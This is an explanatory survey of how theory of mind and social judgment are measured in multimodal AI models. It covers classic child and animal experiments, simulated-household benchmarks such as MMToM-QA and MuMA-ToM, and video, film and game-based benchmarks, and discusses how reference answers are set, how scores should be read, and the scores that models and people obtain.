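# Measuring theory of mind and social judgment in multimodal models

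## Theory of mind, social judgment and the models under test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to explain or predict their behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked whether a chimpanzee has this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others makes it possible to predict what those others will do. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children, and computer scientists now ask it about AI models. Much of the recent work concerns multimodal models, which take images or video, and sometimes audio, together with text. A model receives a clip of people doing something and answers questions about what they believe, want, feel or intend.

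Many of the questions in these tests go beyond mental states to social judgment, which covers any conclusion about people that an observer draws from how they look and act, including their relationships, their roles, the norms they follow and the tone of an interaction. The entry on theory of mind in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) mentions a woman who searches expectantly through her purse and a diner who does a double take at the bill. If the two were sitting at the same restaurant table, an observer who concludes that the woman wants her phone and thinks it is in the purse would be using theory of mind, and that explanation would hold even if the phone were in the car. An observer who concludes that the two are on an early date and that the silence has become awkward would be making social judgments. The two abilities overlap, since it is hard to call a silence awkward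 without some idea of what the people feel. They differ in how an answer can be checked, because the woman can confirm what she was looking for, but sensible observers may disagree about the silence and nobody has the authority to settle it.

Theory of mind is a bundle of abilities. According to OECS, children in North America and Europe first understand that people can want different things, then that they can hold different beliefs about the same situation, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact. Later they understand that someone can believe something false, and last that a person can feel one emotion and display another. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before differing beliefs. A good score on desires is therefore weak evidence of understanding beliefs or hidden emotions. Theory of mind is even less clearly defined for machines. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A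 Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers built systems for years on partial, implicit definitions. Two tests with "theory of mind" in their titles may therefore measure different abilities.

### The Sally-Anne test

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short puppet play. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the original in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith adapted it for autistic children in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). Sally, a doll, puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne, another doll, takes the marble and hides it in her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

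The child saw the marble moved to the box, but Sally did not, so the right answer is the basket. The child has to keep the marble's real location separate from where Sally thinks it is. Experimenters usually add control questions (where is the marble now, where was it at the start) to catch children who lost track of the story. Four-year-olds tend to pass and younger children tend to fail. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) point out in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* that most three-year-olds name the object's real location rather than guessing.

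Anne has to move the marble for the task to test whether a child understands beliefs. If she left it alone, Sally would look in the basket, and a child with no notion of beliefs could predict this just by knowing where the marble is, because Sally's belief would match the facts. Once Anne moves the marble, Sally's belief is false, and only a child who tracks that belief will correctly predict where she looks. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces this point to Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee study.

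A child or a model could pass a false-belief story without theory of mind by always naming the place where Sally left the marble. Researchers can rule this out by adding a true-belief version, in which Sally watches Anne move the marble to the box, so the right answer is the box. Even then, the task requires memory and language as well as theory of mind, which is one reason Bloom and German wanted psychologists to stop using it as the measure of that ability.

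### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes. Arslan and colleagues use a story about a brother and sister to separate the two. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla, who got none, moves it to the toy box. Murat happens to pass the window and sees her do it, but Ayla does not notice him. Later, with both children out of the room, their mother finds the chocolate while cleaning and puts it in the TV stand. Three questions now have three different answers:

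| Question | Order | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chocolate? | Zero (a fact) | TV stand | The mother put it there |
| Where will Murat look for it? | First | Toy box | He saw Ayla through the window and missed what the mother did |
| Where does Ayla think Murat will look? | Second | Drawer | She does not know that he saw her |

The mother's part in the story ensures that each mistake produces a different answer. Without it, the chocolate would stay in the toy box, and a child who wrongly answered "toy box" to the last question might be reporting either the chocolate's real location or Murat's belief. When Arslan and colleagues gave such three-location stories to 72 children aged five and six, only 17% of the answers to the second-order question were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% matched Murat's own belief and 29% matched the real location. Most of the errors therefore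 came from children who had reasoned about Murat's belief but stopped one level short. Writers of multiple-choice tests can likewise make each wrong option correspond to a different mistake.

Second-order stories take children longer to master. In a classic one, an ice-cream seller decides to move from the park and tells two children separately, so one of them does not know that the other knows. Children typically pass it at about seven, according to *Desires and beliefs*, a study of second-order reasoning in preschool and school-age children. *Pretense and Executive Function* showed its participants the story twice on video.

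### From stories and shapes to people on video

Video has been part of this research since Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee study. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second tapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. The trainer froze the last five seconds on the screen, offered her two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer.

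The machine tests, however, drew more on an older film with no people in it. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, frame by frame around a rectangle with a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people. Another 36 students answered questions about the shapes as persons. Nearly all of them (97%) called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it, and 92% said the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman, while one student saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late.

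The film prompted viewers to use both theory of mind (the disc is afraid, the triangle wants to catch it) and social judgment (bully, sweetheart, mother). Heider and Simmel wanted to know which movements produce which impressions, so the viewers' stories did not have to agree or be correct. A benchmark for machines needs a correct answer to score against, so its designers usually fix the shapes' goals first and generate the animation from them.

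The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts experiments on infants. A simple shape moves around a grid seen from above. In eight opening trials it goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same spot. Then the objects swap places. In one ending the shape takes a new path to the same object, and in the other it takes the familiar path to the other object. Infants in comparable experiments look longer at the second ending, apparently because they took the earlier trips to show a preference for the object and not the place. A model succeeds if it also treats that ending as less plausible, even though the movement looks more like the earlier trials. Other BIB episodes test whether a model ties a preference to a particular agent, and whether it predicts that an agent will fetch a key only when a barrier blocks the way to its goal. AGENT,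 a benchmark from the same year, also tests goals and efficient movement. According to Gandhi and colleagues, AGENT is backed by behavioural data from adults but shows only a single rational agent, whereas BIB adds irrational agents and scenes with more than one agent. BIB tests goals and preferences but not beliefs.

*PHASE* (2021) adds relationships to what the observer must judge. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues used a physics engine and a planning program to animate pairs of agents. The version described in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 500 animations, and each agent has one of 36 possible goals, such as moving a ball to a certain corner or keeping the other agent away from one. An observer has to name both agents' goals and say whether the pair is friendly, neutral or adversarial. An observer who relies on shared movement alone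 will mistake rivals for friends, because two agents stay attached to a ball and move with it whether they are carrying it together or fighting over it.

Heider and Simmel deliberately left out faces. Video of people includes them, along with gaze, speech and the objects people reach for. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 theory-of-mind benchmarks in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* and found a progression from plain written stories, to stories with higher-order beliefs, to moving scenes with several kinds of input. Some of those scenes come from simulated households, where the designers can record what each character has seen, and others come from footage of real people. The medium matters because a written story states the crucial fact, such as that Sally went out, while a viewer of a video has to notice that she left, or that she was still in the room but facing the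 other way. The viewer also has to interpret actions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a person picking up a cup may want a drink or may be about to hand the cup to someone else.

### What reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, small units of text that it converts into lists of numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that multimodal models turn images, audio and video into tokens as well. When a model is asked about a video, software usually picks still frames from the clip, often at even intervals, and an encoder converts each frame into tokens. If the model accepts sound, the soundtrack becomes tokens too. Otherwise, the testers may supply a transcript of the speech or leave the speech out. The model then receives the question as text, with any answer options, and generates its reply.

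Every frame adds tokens, which increase processing time and cost, so testers limit the number of frames. A one-minute clip at 25 frames per second contains 1,500 frames, but a model may receive only 60 of them, or eight. If someone in the clip glances at a door for half a second, sampling one frame per second gives a one in two chance of catching the glance. With eight evenly spaced frames, 7.5 seconds apart, the chance drops to one in fifteen.

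Missing a few frames of a video would hardly matter for a question about a landscape, but it can reverse the answer to a question about beliefs. Suppose the story of Ayla and Murat were a silent film in which Murat's look through the window lasts half a second. If no frame catches it, the model could reason correctly from what it was shown and still wrongly conclude that Murat saw nothing and will look in the drawer. Transcripts lose information too, since "nice haircut" reads the same whether or not the speaker meant it. A low score on a video test may therefore reflect poor reasoning, poor vision or missing input. To begin to tell these apart, readers need to know how many frames the model received and whether it had sound.

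### Reading a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually each with a reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. In multiple choice, the model picks from a list that contains the reference answer and one or more wrong options, called distractors. In a free answer, the model composes its own response, and a person or another model judges whether it is good enough. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, and the human baseline is the score people get on the same questions.

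Sarah's test, for example, had 24 trials with two photographs each, so it was multiple choice with a single distractor. She chose correctly 21 times, an accuracy of 87.5%. The chance level was 50%, or about 12 correct choices. Premack and Woodruff don't report a human baseline, but if people had averaged 23 out of 24 on the same test, it would be about 96%, and Sarah would be about eight points below it.

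The score expected from guessing depends on the test's format. It would be 25% with four photographs per trial and is usually close to zero with free answers, so a score of 50% can be no better than guessing on one test and well above it on another. The baseline also rises when some answers are correct more often than others. Of the 500 PHASE animations, 200 show friendly pairs, 192 adversarial and 108 neutral. A model that always answered "friendly" would be right 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three labels.

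An overall accuracy score can also hide where the errors fall. Sarah made all three of her mistakes on one of the four problems, in which the actor had to lift cement blocks off a box before he could move it out of the way. Premack and Woodruff suspected that an animal as strong as a chimpanzee would see little point in unloading the box first.

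## Simulated households with known mental states

Reference answers to questions about someone's mind are hard to find. Designers who use footage of real people can ask viewers what the person in the clip wanted, but the viewers may all make the same mistake. Other designers simulate the scene by giving a computer-controlled character a goal and some beliefs, letting software choose its actions, and recording the result. The software uses the goal and beliefs to choose each action, so it can store them with the video and no annotator has to guess them. The benchmarks MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM use this method in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments.

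### From a list of steps to a character with beliefs

*VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) describes household activities as programs, which are lists of simple steps that a character carries out in order. The program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit down, and watch. Online workers first described everyday activities in words, then translated the descriptions into steps using an interface based on one that teaches children to code. They had to translate them because people leave out steps that seem obvious, such as sitting down on the sofa. A game engine then animated the steps in six homes with an average of 357 objects each. Because the simulator generates every object and movement, it can record where each object is and when each action happens.

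Such a program fixes what a character does but contains no reason for doing it. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch-And-Help*, added characters that plan for themselves. Each character has a goal, written as a condition on the apartment, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. It also has a belief about each object, in the form of a list of places where the object might be and a probability for each. At the start, every place is equally likely. The character can see what is in the same room, except for things inside closed containers. At every step the software does the following:

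1. Update the beliefs. If the character opens a cabinet and finds no wine glass, the cabinet drops off the list of places where that glass might be.
2. Pick one arrangement of objects that fits the beliefs, and search for a plan that would reach the goal if the objects really were arranged that way.
3. Carry out the first action of the plan, then start again.

False beliefs arise in this system without special scripting. If the belief the software picks for a character puts the cupcake in the fridge, the character will head for the fridge even though the cupcake is in the microwave. If one character moves a plate while another is in the next room, the absent character's belief goes out of date, as Sally's did.

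### One person looking for something

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the same planning software to make 134 videos of a person looking for things around an apartment. The videos average 1,462 frames and 36 actions. The benchmark has 600 two-option questions about different moments in the videos. Along with the video, a model receives a text that lists what is in the apartment and what the person has done so far. GPT-4 polished these texts, but their content comes from the simulator's records.

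The reference answer to each question is the option that the evidence supports, which may not be the goal the character actually had. Early in a search, someone who wants a plate and someone who wants a cupcake may open the same cabinets, and no viewer could tell them apart. Jin and colleagues therefore wrote a program, which they call an ideal observer, to work out which explanations are still possible at each step. It discards any belief that conflicts with what the character has seen. Then it simulates what the character would do under each remaining combination of goal and belief, and discards the combinations that don't match the character's actions. The right option in a question comes from the remaining explanations and the wrong option from the discarded ones.

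In one example, Emily starts in the bathroom, walks to the kitchen, opens and closes the sixth cabinet, and heads towards the fourth. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The video shows a wine glass in plain view on a kitchen table, and Emily walks past without picking it up. If she had wanted a wine glass, she would have stopped searching there. The cabinets and the microwave are closed, so the video alone can't show whether a cupcake is any more plausible. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets, so Emily hasn't found it yet and could still be looking for it. If the cupcake had been in the sixth cabinet, which she closed without taking anything, the same walk would have been evidence against the cupcake too.

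The text alone is less conclusive. It places the wine glass on one of the kitchen tables, and a reader might suspect that Emily saw it, but only the video shows her passing it. Even with both sources, the cupcake is only the more likely answer, since Emily might have missed the glass. Jin and colleagues intended one option in each question to be much more likely than the other, but neither to be certainly true or false.

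The questions come in seven types, three about beliefs (100 questions each) and four about goals (75 each). Most of them ask about a goal or a belief on the assumption of something about the other:

| Type | What happens | What the question assumes | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Elizabeth is about to open the fridge, which has wine in it | She wants wine | She thinks there is wine in the fridge |
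| False belief | Jennifer is about to open a cabinet with no cupcake in it | She wants a cupcake | She thinks there is a cupcake in the cabinet |
| Belief over a longer search | Charles passes the fridge without checking it and tries other places | He wants salmon | He thinks there is no salmon in the fridge |
| Goal with a true belief | James left the apples he found in the fridge and now approaches a cabinet with apples and wine | Nothing | He wants wine, not an apple |
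| Goal with a false belief | Mark walks towards a cabinet with a water glass in it | He thinks there is no water glass in it | He wants a cupcake, not a water glass |
| Goal after a belief changes | Mary opens a cabinet with chips in it and closes it again | Nothing | She wants a condiment bottle, not chips |
| Goal and future actions | William leaves a wine glass in one cabinet and heads for another, in the direction of a dishwasher with a bowl in it | Nothing | He wants the bowl, not a wine glass |

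Elizabeth and Jennifer do the same thing, and the right answer has the same form for both, because people open the places where they expect to find what they want. Only the contents of the container differ. A model that confuses Jennifer's belief with the facts will be right about Elizabeth and wrong about Jennifer, so the two types form a pair like the true-belief and false-belief versions of the Sally-Anne story.

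Under this design, the right option is always "there is" in the first two types and always "there isn't" in the longer searches, so a program that always picked "there is" would get 200 of the 300 belief questions right without using the video or the text. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, searched eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts and found them in four text-only sets but not in MMToM-QA or MuMA-ToM. However, they counted a simple answering rule as a shortcut only if it beat guessing by 20 percentage points, and always picking "there is" beats guessing by about 17 points on the belief questions and by less on the whole benchmark.

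### Two people who may help or hinder

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts two characters into VirtualHome together, so that one can mislead the other. It has 225 interactions, averaging about 36 seconds, and 900 questions with three options each. The questions divide equally among three subjects: where a character believes an object is, what the character's social goal is (to help the other, hinder them or act independently), and what the character believes the other wants.

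For each interaction, software samples an apartment, the positions of the objects, the characters' starting rooms and what each character wants to find or move. It also samples whether a character starts with a true belief, a false belief or no idea, and whether that character will help, hinder or ignore the other. A method from *GOMA* (2024), a study of household assistants that cooperate with people, then generates the characters' actions and conversation. When both characters are in the same room and one is unsure enough about where an object is, that character asks the other. The other replies according to its own belief, or contradicts that belief if it is trying to hinder. GPT-4o rewrites the exchange as everyday speech.

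Conversations like this occur in 150 of the interactions. In the remaining 75, the characters don't speak. Each wants the same object in a different place, so one of them moves it after the other has put it down.

In one conversation, Kevin asks Jessica where the magazine is, and she says she found one in the bedroom cabinet. The video shows Kevin looking in the cabinet, where there is no magazine. Was Jessica trying to help him, trying to stop him from finding it, or indifferent?

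To answer, an observer has to consider three things about Jessica's mind: what she thinks Kevin wants, where she thinks the magazine is, and what she wants for Kevin. His question takes care of what she thinks he wants. If indifference is set aside for simplicity, four combinations remain, and each leads her to give a different kind of directions:

| | She thinks the magazine is in the bedroom cabinet | She thinks it is somewhere else |
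|---|---|---|
| She wants to help | She sends him to the bedroom cabinet | She sends him somewhere else |
| She wants to hinder | She sends him somewhere else | She may send him to the bedroom cabinet |

Kevin is looking for a magazine, and Jessica sends him to the bedroom cabinet, where he doesn't find one. She may have wanted to help and been mistaken, or she may have wanted to hinder him and lied. Both explanations fit everything in the scene, so Shi and colleagues add to the question the assumption that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet. This rules out an honest mistake, so the reference answer is that she was trying to prevent Kevin from finding the magazine.

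The scene and the question together therefore have to settle two of the three mental variables before the third can have a single best answer. The designers can choose which one to ask about. If they had stated that Jessica wanted to help, they could have used the same scene to ask about her belief, and the answer would have been that she wrongly thought the magazine was in the cabinet.

In a similar scene, John asks for beer, Mary sends him to the coffee table, and he finds beer there. Although Mary appears to help, the question assumes that she was trying to hinder John and asks where she was least likely to believe the beer was. The answer is the coffee table, because she meant to send him to the wrong place and picked the right one by accident.

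When a question asks what one character thinks another wants, each answer option includes an assumption about whether the first character meant to help or hinder. In one example, David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah later moves it to the coffee table. One option is that Sarah thought the book was already where David wanted it and moved it to help him. Another is that she thought he wanted it on the coffee table and moved it there to hinder him. Neither makes sense. The third option, that she thought he wanted it on the coffee table and moved it there to help, is coherent and is the reference answer. An equally coherent explanation, that Sarah thought David wanted the book on the desk and moved it to annoy him, isn't among the options. David's actual wishes don't matter because the question is only about what Sarah thinks they are.

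These assumptions make the questions fair, but they remove part of the problem people face in ordinary life. Nobody would tell Kevin that Jessica knew what was in the cabinet, so he would have to judge that from how she had treated him before, or from her expression when he came back without the magazine. A correct answer shows that a model can work out her intention once told what she knew, which is easier than working out both.

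### What the text and the video each contribute

Both benchmarks combine text with video, but they divide the information differently. In MMToM-QA, the text describes the whole apartment and the person's actions, and the video shows the same events. Testers can therefore give a model the text, the video or both, and compare the results. Shi and colleagues object that this overlap also makes it hard to tell which information a model could have obtained from only one source. The overlap is only partial. In Emily's case, the video adds her route past the wine glass, and the text adds the contents of closed containers.

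In MuMA-ToM, the text and the video are each supposed to supply a separate part of the story. If the characters talk, the text contains the conversation and the video shows what they do. If they don't, the text describes one half of the events and the video shows the other, in either order. Jessica's question requires both sources, because the conversation tells us where she sent Kevin and the video shows that the magazine wasn't there.

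The separation is less strict than it sounds. The videos include the conversation as captions, so a model given only the video may still be able to read it. Mary's question can also be answered from the text alone. If Mary named the coffee table to mislead John, she thought the beer was not there, regardless of what John finds.

MMToM-QA questions also come with much more text, averaging 1,595 tokens, most of it irrelevant to the answer, compared with 136 for MuMA-ToM. MMToM-QA therefore also tests whether a model can find the relevant item in a long inventory. MuMA-ToM has no inventory, so an observer has to infer where objects were from what the characters pick up. The objects are often small or partly hidden, so more depends on the model's visual perception.

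### Control and scale against a narrow range of behaviour

The main advantage of simulation is control. Designers can keep an action the same and change only whether the belief behind it is true, which would be laborious with actors and nearly impossible with existing footage. Shi and colleagues balance true and false beliefs, and helping and hindering, so that a model cannot do well by assuming that everyone is truthful and kind. Simulation also makes new scenes easier to produce and avoids filming people in their homes. Jin and colleagues generated another 1,000 videos just for training. Researchers who want tighter control can use simpler worlds, such as the coloured rooms on a grid in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025).

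The drawback is that the characters do very little. The original VirtualHome animated only twelve kinds of action, including walking, grabbing, opening, sitting down and looking at something, but not smiling or shrugging. Everyone in MMToM-QA is looking for an object, and Jin and colleagues list emotions among the things they still want to add. MuMA-ToM adds conversation and deceit, but the conversations are about where objects are, and the only social goals are helping, hindering and acting independently. A high score on either benchmark is evidence about a model's ability to follow a search, but provides little evidence about whether it would notice that someone is embarrassed.

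It is also unclear how closely the characters' searches resemble human ones. Liu and colleagues credit MuMA-ToM with ecological validity, meaning that its scenes resemble real life. Shi and colleagues rely for this on the *Watch-And-Help* study, in which Puig and colleagues asked eight people to watch 15 videos each and rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the character behaved like a human with the same goal. Characters run by the planning software averaged 3.38 and characters controlled by people averaged 3.72, a difference that was not statistically significant.

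The study had so few raters that it could easily have missed a modest difference. The human-controlled characters were also a lenient comparison, because people controlled them by picking actions from a menu in the same simulator, and raters were told to ignore how the bodies moved. Some raters still noticed that the software-controlled characters occasionally searched rooms in a strange order. The rated videos showed one character at a time, so they don't show whether the two-person scenes look natural. In another part of the study, a simulated character and a helper with a conflicting goal got stuck moving the same wine glass back and forth, while a human player in the same position dealt with the other objects before returning to the glass.

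The reference answers in MMToM-QA depend on how the software makes characters behave. In the question about Charles, a model has to accept that a man looking for salmon would skip the fridge and walk to the dishwasher. The question rules out the conclusion most people would sooner draw, that he wasn't looking for salmon. Still, such oddities can't confuse people much, since they answer about 93% of the questions correctly on both benchmarks.

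To get somewhat more natural behaviour, Jin and colleagues had three people who were new to the system steer the character through two unfamiliar apartments. This produced 40 more videos and 120 questions. The participants decided where to look, but they were still searching for assigned objects. *MindPower* (2025) covers a wider range of situations. Its simulated homes include a wheelchair user and a child who cannot reach high places, and an observer has to infer what they need from their circumstances as well as their movements. GPT-4o wrote the story scripts for its false-belief scenes, so the characters' beliefs in those scenes depend on the model having written a consistent story.

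## Questions about films, web clips and games

*R3-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about web videos, opens with a clip from a 2014 football match between Spain and Chile. A man holds out his hand to someone who fails to notice, then moves it to his head as if he had meant to do that all along. A bystander pats him on the shoulder, and he shrugs. The paper's explanation is that the man was embarrassed and trying to hide it, and that the bystander realized this and offered comfort.

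Most viewers would accept that explanation, but nobody can look it up the way designers can look up a simulated character's beliefs. The man could perhaps say what he felt, but designers who collect clips from the web don't usually interview the people in them. A film character has no feelings to report, though the writer and actor may have had some in mind. Designers therefore need another source for the reference answer, and their choice affects how far a score can be trusted.

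### Answers from viewers

The simplest solution is to ask people who have watched the video, as Amir Zadeh and colleagues did for Social-IQ (2019). It has about 7,000 multiple-choice questions on YouTube clips of people interacting. Social-IQ 2.0, by Alex Wilf and colleagues (2023), has about 6,000 questions on 1,000 videos. Both ask about beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions. Researchers still use the second version, although others have found faults in some of its questions. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *AffToM* that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 65.1% on Social-IQ 2.0, and 70.0% after extra training on social questions.

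An annotator's answer is one viewer's judgment, so designers usually ask a second person to check it. For *R3-VQA*, 201 participants searched YouTube for clips and wrote questions that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly. Each question then needed independent approval from two experts, and 316 of the 667 submissions received it. Some of the rejected questions had more than one plausible answer, and others required background that the clip didn't provide.

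The experts also drew a causal chain for each clip, linking events to mental states. For the handshake, a chain could run from the ignored hand to the embarrassment, then to the gesture meant to hide it. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the parts of these chains into another 4,840 questions, which the experts checked. GPT-4o was also the best model tested, scoring 83.1% on these questions, compared with 90.9% for people. On the questions written by participants, it scored 53.8% and people scored 80.1%. *R3-VQA* attributes the lower scores to the multi-step reasoning that the participants' questions require. The way these questions were selected must have contributed too, since a strong model had already answered each one incorrectly.

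Causal chains also make it possible to check whether a model understands a whole episode. GPT-4o answered every question correctly for 29.4% of the chains, compared with 41.9% for people. Chains average about 14 questions and a single wrong answer fails the whole chain, which helps explain the low human figure.

Viewers can interpret the people on screen more reliably when those people want to be understood. *MIMEQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) uses 101 videos of mime, in which performers tell a story without speech or props. A viewer has to tell from the movements alone that someone is pretending to hold a newspaper or play the violin. One question is why a man gets a woman to look the other way, and the answer is that he wants to steal her food. An annotator wrote each question and answer, a second person watched the video and answered independently, and the researchers dropped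 questions on which the two disagreed.

MimeQA uses mime performances, which lack the dialogue that carries much of the information in most other clips. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.3%, the best result of seven models, while people scored 86.0%. On questions about what the performer was pretending to hold or do, it scored 28.4% and people 89.8%. A model that can't recognize an imaginary object, such as a newspaper, will have trouble following the story around it. Gemini scored much higher on the theory-of-mind questions, at 54.7%, but people reached 93.3%.

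### Drafts from a language model

Writing thousands of questions by hand is slow, so designers increasingly use a model to write the first draft. For *SIV-Bench*, Kong, Zu and colleagues (2025) collected 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube, covering 14 kinds of relationship, such as parent and child or boss and employee. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated about ten questions with answers for each clip, and GPT-4o mini then added four plausible wrong answers to each question.

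Three models attempted all the questions, and the researchers discarded those that all three got right. At least two people reviewed each remaining question, and it stayed only if they independently agreed on the answer. This left 3,096 of the roughly 27,000 drafts. Annotators wrote another 2,359 questions themselves, bringing the total to 5,455.

The reviewers were important because the instructions told Gemini to answer confidently and to avoid words such as "could" and "might", so a guess about someone's motives would look like a fact. Requiring agreement removes many of these guesses, but also removes scenes that people reasonably read in different ways.

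Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the full test, at 62.4% with subtitles. It scored 85.4% on questions about what is visible in the scene, 54.9% on emotions, intentions, attitudes and relationships, and 61.5% on what would happen next or under different circumstances. The models struggled most with relationships. They often mistook a boss and an employee for colleagues, or a coach and a player for teammates, missing the difference in authority.

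Kong and colleagues tested people on only the 200 questions on which the models had made the most errors. People scored 74.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, scored 45.5%. This 29-point difference probably exaggerates the gap on the full test, because the questions were selected for being hard for models.

Hu and colleagues used models to draft questions about what one person thinks another person feels, which is a harder subject. In one of their videos, a wife sees a forged medical report saying that her husband is infertile. He realises that she believes it and concludes that she feels wronged. Later he sees her find the genuine report and concludes that she feels disbelief and guilt. What he thinks she feels is a second-order question like the one about Murat and Ayla, but it is about a feeling.

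OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the existing models in that study, answered 71.7% of the questions about individuals correctly and 52.1% of the nested ones. Subtitles raised these scores to 76.1% and 57.0%. People scored 84.6% on the nested questions in a smaller sample. Some nested questions come in pairs, one about the moment before a revelation and one about the moment after. Models more often got only the later question right than only the earlier one. Hu and colleagues interpret this as models attributing later information to characters who don't yet have it.

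### Answers from what happens later

A longer video may confirm or correct a viewer's first impression. For example, a film's audience might learn only in the last scene that a friendly visitor was lying in the first. *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 2,300 four-option questions about short films. A film's writer decides what the characters know and want, and usually has to make enough of this clear for the story to work. But somebody still has to interpret the plot, and some writers leave a character's motives open on purpose.

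According to *CoMMET* (2026), another multimodal benchmark, MoMentS covers all seven kinds of mental state in the ATOMS taxonomy, a wider range than the household tests. Villa-Cueva and colleagues found that seeing the film generally helped models, though the models still made poor use of the visuals. Models that heard the dialogue did no better overall than models that read a transcript.

Some of the difficulty comes from how models approach the questions. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) describes a prompt that has a model consider what it perceives, then the situation, then the social norms that apply. The prompt raised accuracy on MoMentS by 5.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Cuzzolin lists a larger set, MovieGraph-ToM, which has 65,600 questions on 30 feature films.

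Everyday footage is unscripted, but it still shows what the person did next. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos from cameras that people wore during ordinary activities. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, read a written description of everything the wearer did in a five-minute clip. It chose a moment and stated the wearer's goal, the next actions and the belief that led to them. It then wrote the wrong answer options from a description that stopped at that moment. The model under test also sees nothing after that moment.

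The next actions are the best supported of the three answers because they are in the recording. The goal can be inferred fairly safely from a longer stretch of behaviour. The belief is GPT-4 Turbo's explanation of the behaviour, and the researchers could check only whether it was reasonable. Even a recorded action can be an unfair answer, since people sometimes do something nobody could have predicted.

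The scores suggest that this happens fairly often. People chose the right goal nearly 90% of the time, the right next actions 77% and the right belief 70%. Most models scored above 80% on goals when given enough of the preceding video or its description, but none scored much above 50% on beliefs or actions. The first-person view also makes the task harder because the wearer's face is out of sight, so a viewer has to rely on the hands, the surroundings and where the camera turns.

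Later work has tried to raise these scores without retraining the models. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of two open models so that they relied more on the picture and less on the wording of the question. Both models improved on EgoToM.

### Answers from a script

Designers can avoid part of the problem by inventing the scene. For *GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts in cognitive science and social psychology wrote 240 scenarios and specified each character's private intentions before language models generated the dialogue. Each scenario comes with a single generated picture instead of a video.

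The questions are about how people's mental states interact in a group. In the Abilene paradox, every member of a group privately dislikes a plan but goes along with it because the others seem to want it. Someone could describe each member's wishes correctly and still wrongly predict that the group would drop the plan. Three levels of questions therefore cover individuals, and four cover tension in the group, the effects of hierarchy, the final decision and the reasons for it.

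On GroupToM-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.6% on the individual levels and 56.3% on the group levels, while people averaged 90.2% and 89.2%. When GPT-4o wrongly predicted a group's decision, it had most often expected everyone to settle on something sensible. The experts wrote the outcomes as well as the intentions, however, so the outcomes depend on their theory of how groups behave. Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points, so the benchmark largely tests understanding of dialogue.

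### A game that records its own story

A video game with several possible endings can show what would have happened if the characters had acted differently, which films and web clips can't. In *Detroit: Become Human*, a game about androids, the player decides what the main characters say and do. Each of its 32 chapters has a flowchart of every path the story can take, and players have posted recordings of the alternatives on YouTube. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 532 questions from these recordings for *SocialReasonBench*.

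In one scene, a negotiator can send away a police helicopter or refuse to. If it stays, the character they are negotiating with becomes more agitated. Huang and colleagues can show the version in which it leaves and ask what a refusal would have caused, because another recording contains the answer. They can also show the breakdown and ask what led to it. They call the first kind of question counterfactual and the second causal.

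The game also displays messages when a relationship has improved or a mission has become more likely to succeed. Its flowchart shows which conditions open up a branch. For example, if a character can refuse to cooperate only when trust is low, a refusal means that trust was low.

These records are better for some questions than for others. Huang and colleagues could look up 56.4% of the reference answers on the screen or in the flowchart. They had to derive the rest from the script and the course of the story, including 57% of the answers about intentions and 66% of those about emotions. The game tracks trust between characters but rarely records that somebody is ashamed. Gemini models did the initial interpretation and wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them, so the answers about emotions have a similar basis to those in SIV-Bench. For 21 moral dilemmas, the reference answer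 is the option most players chose.

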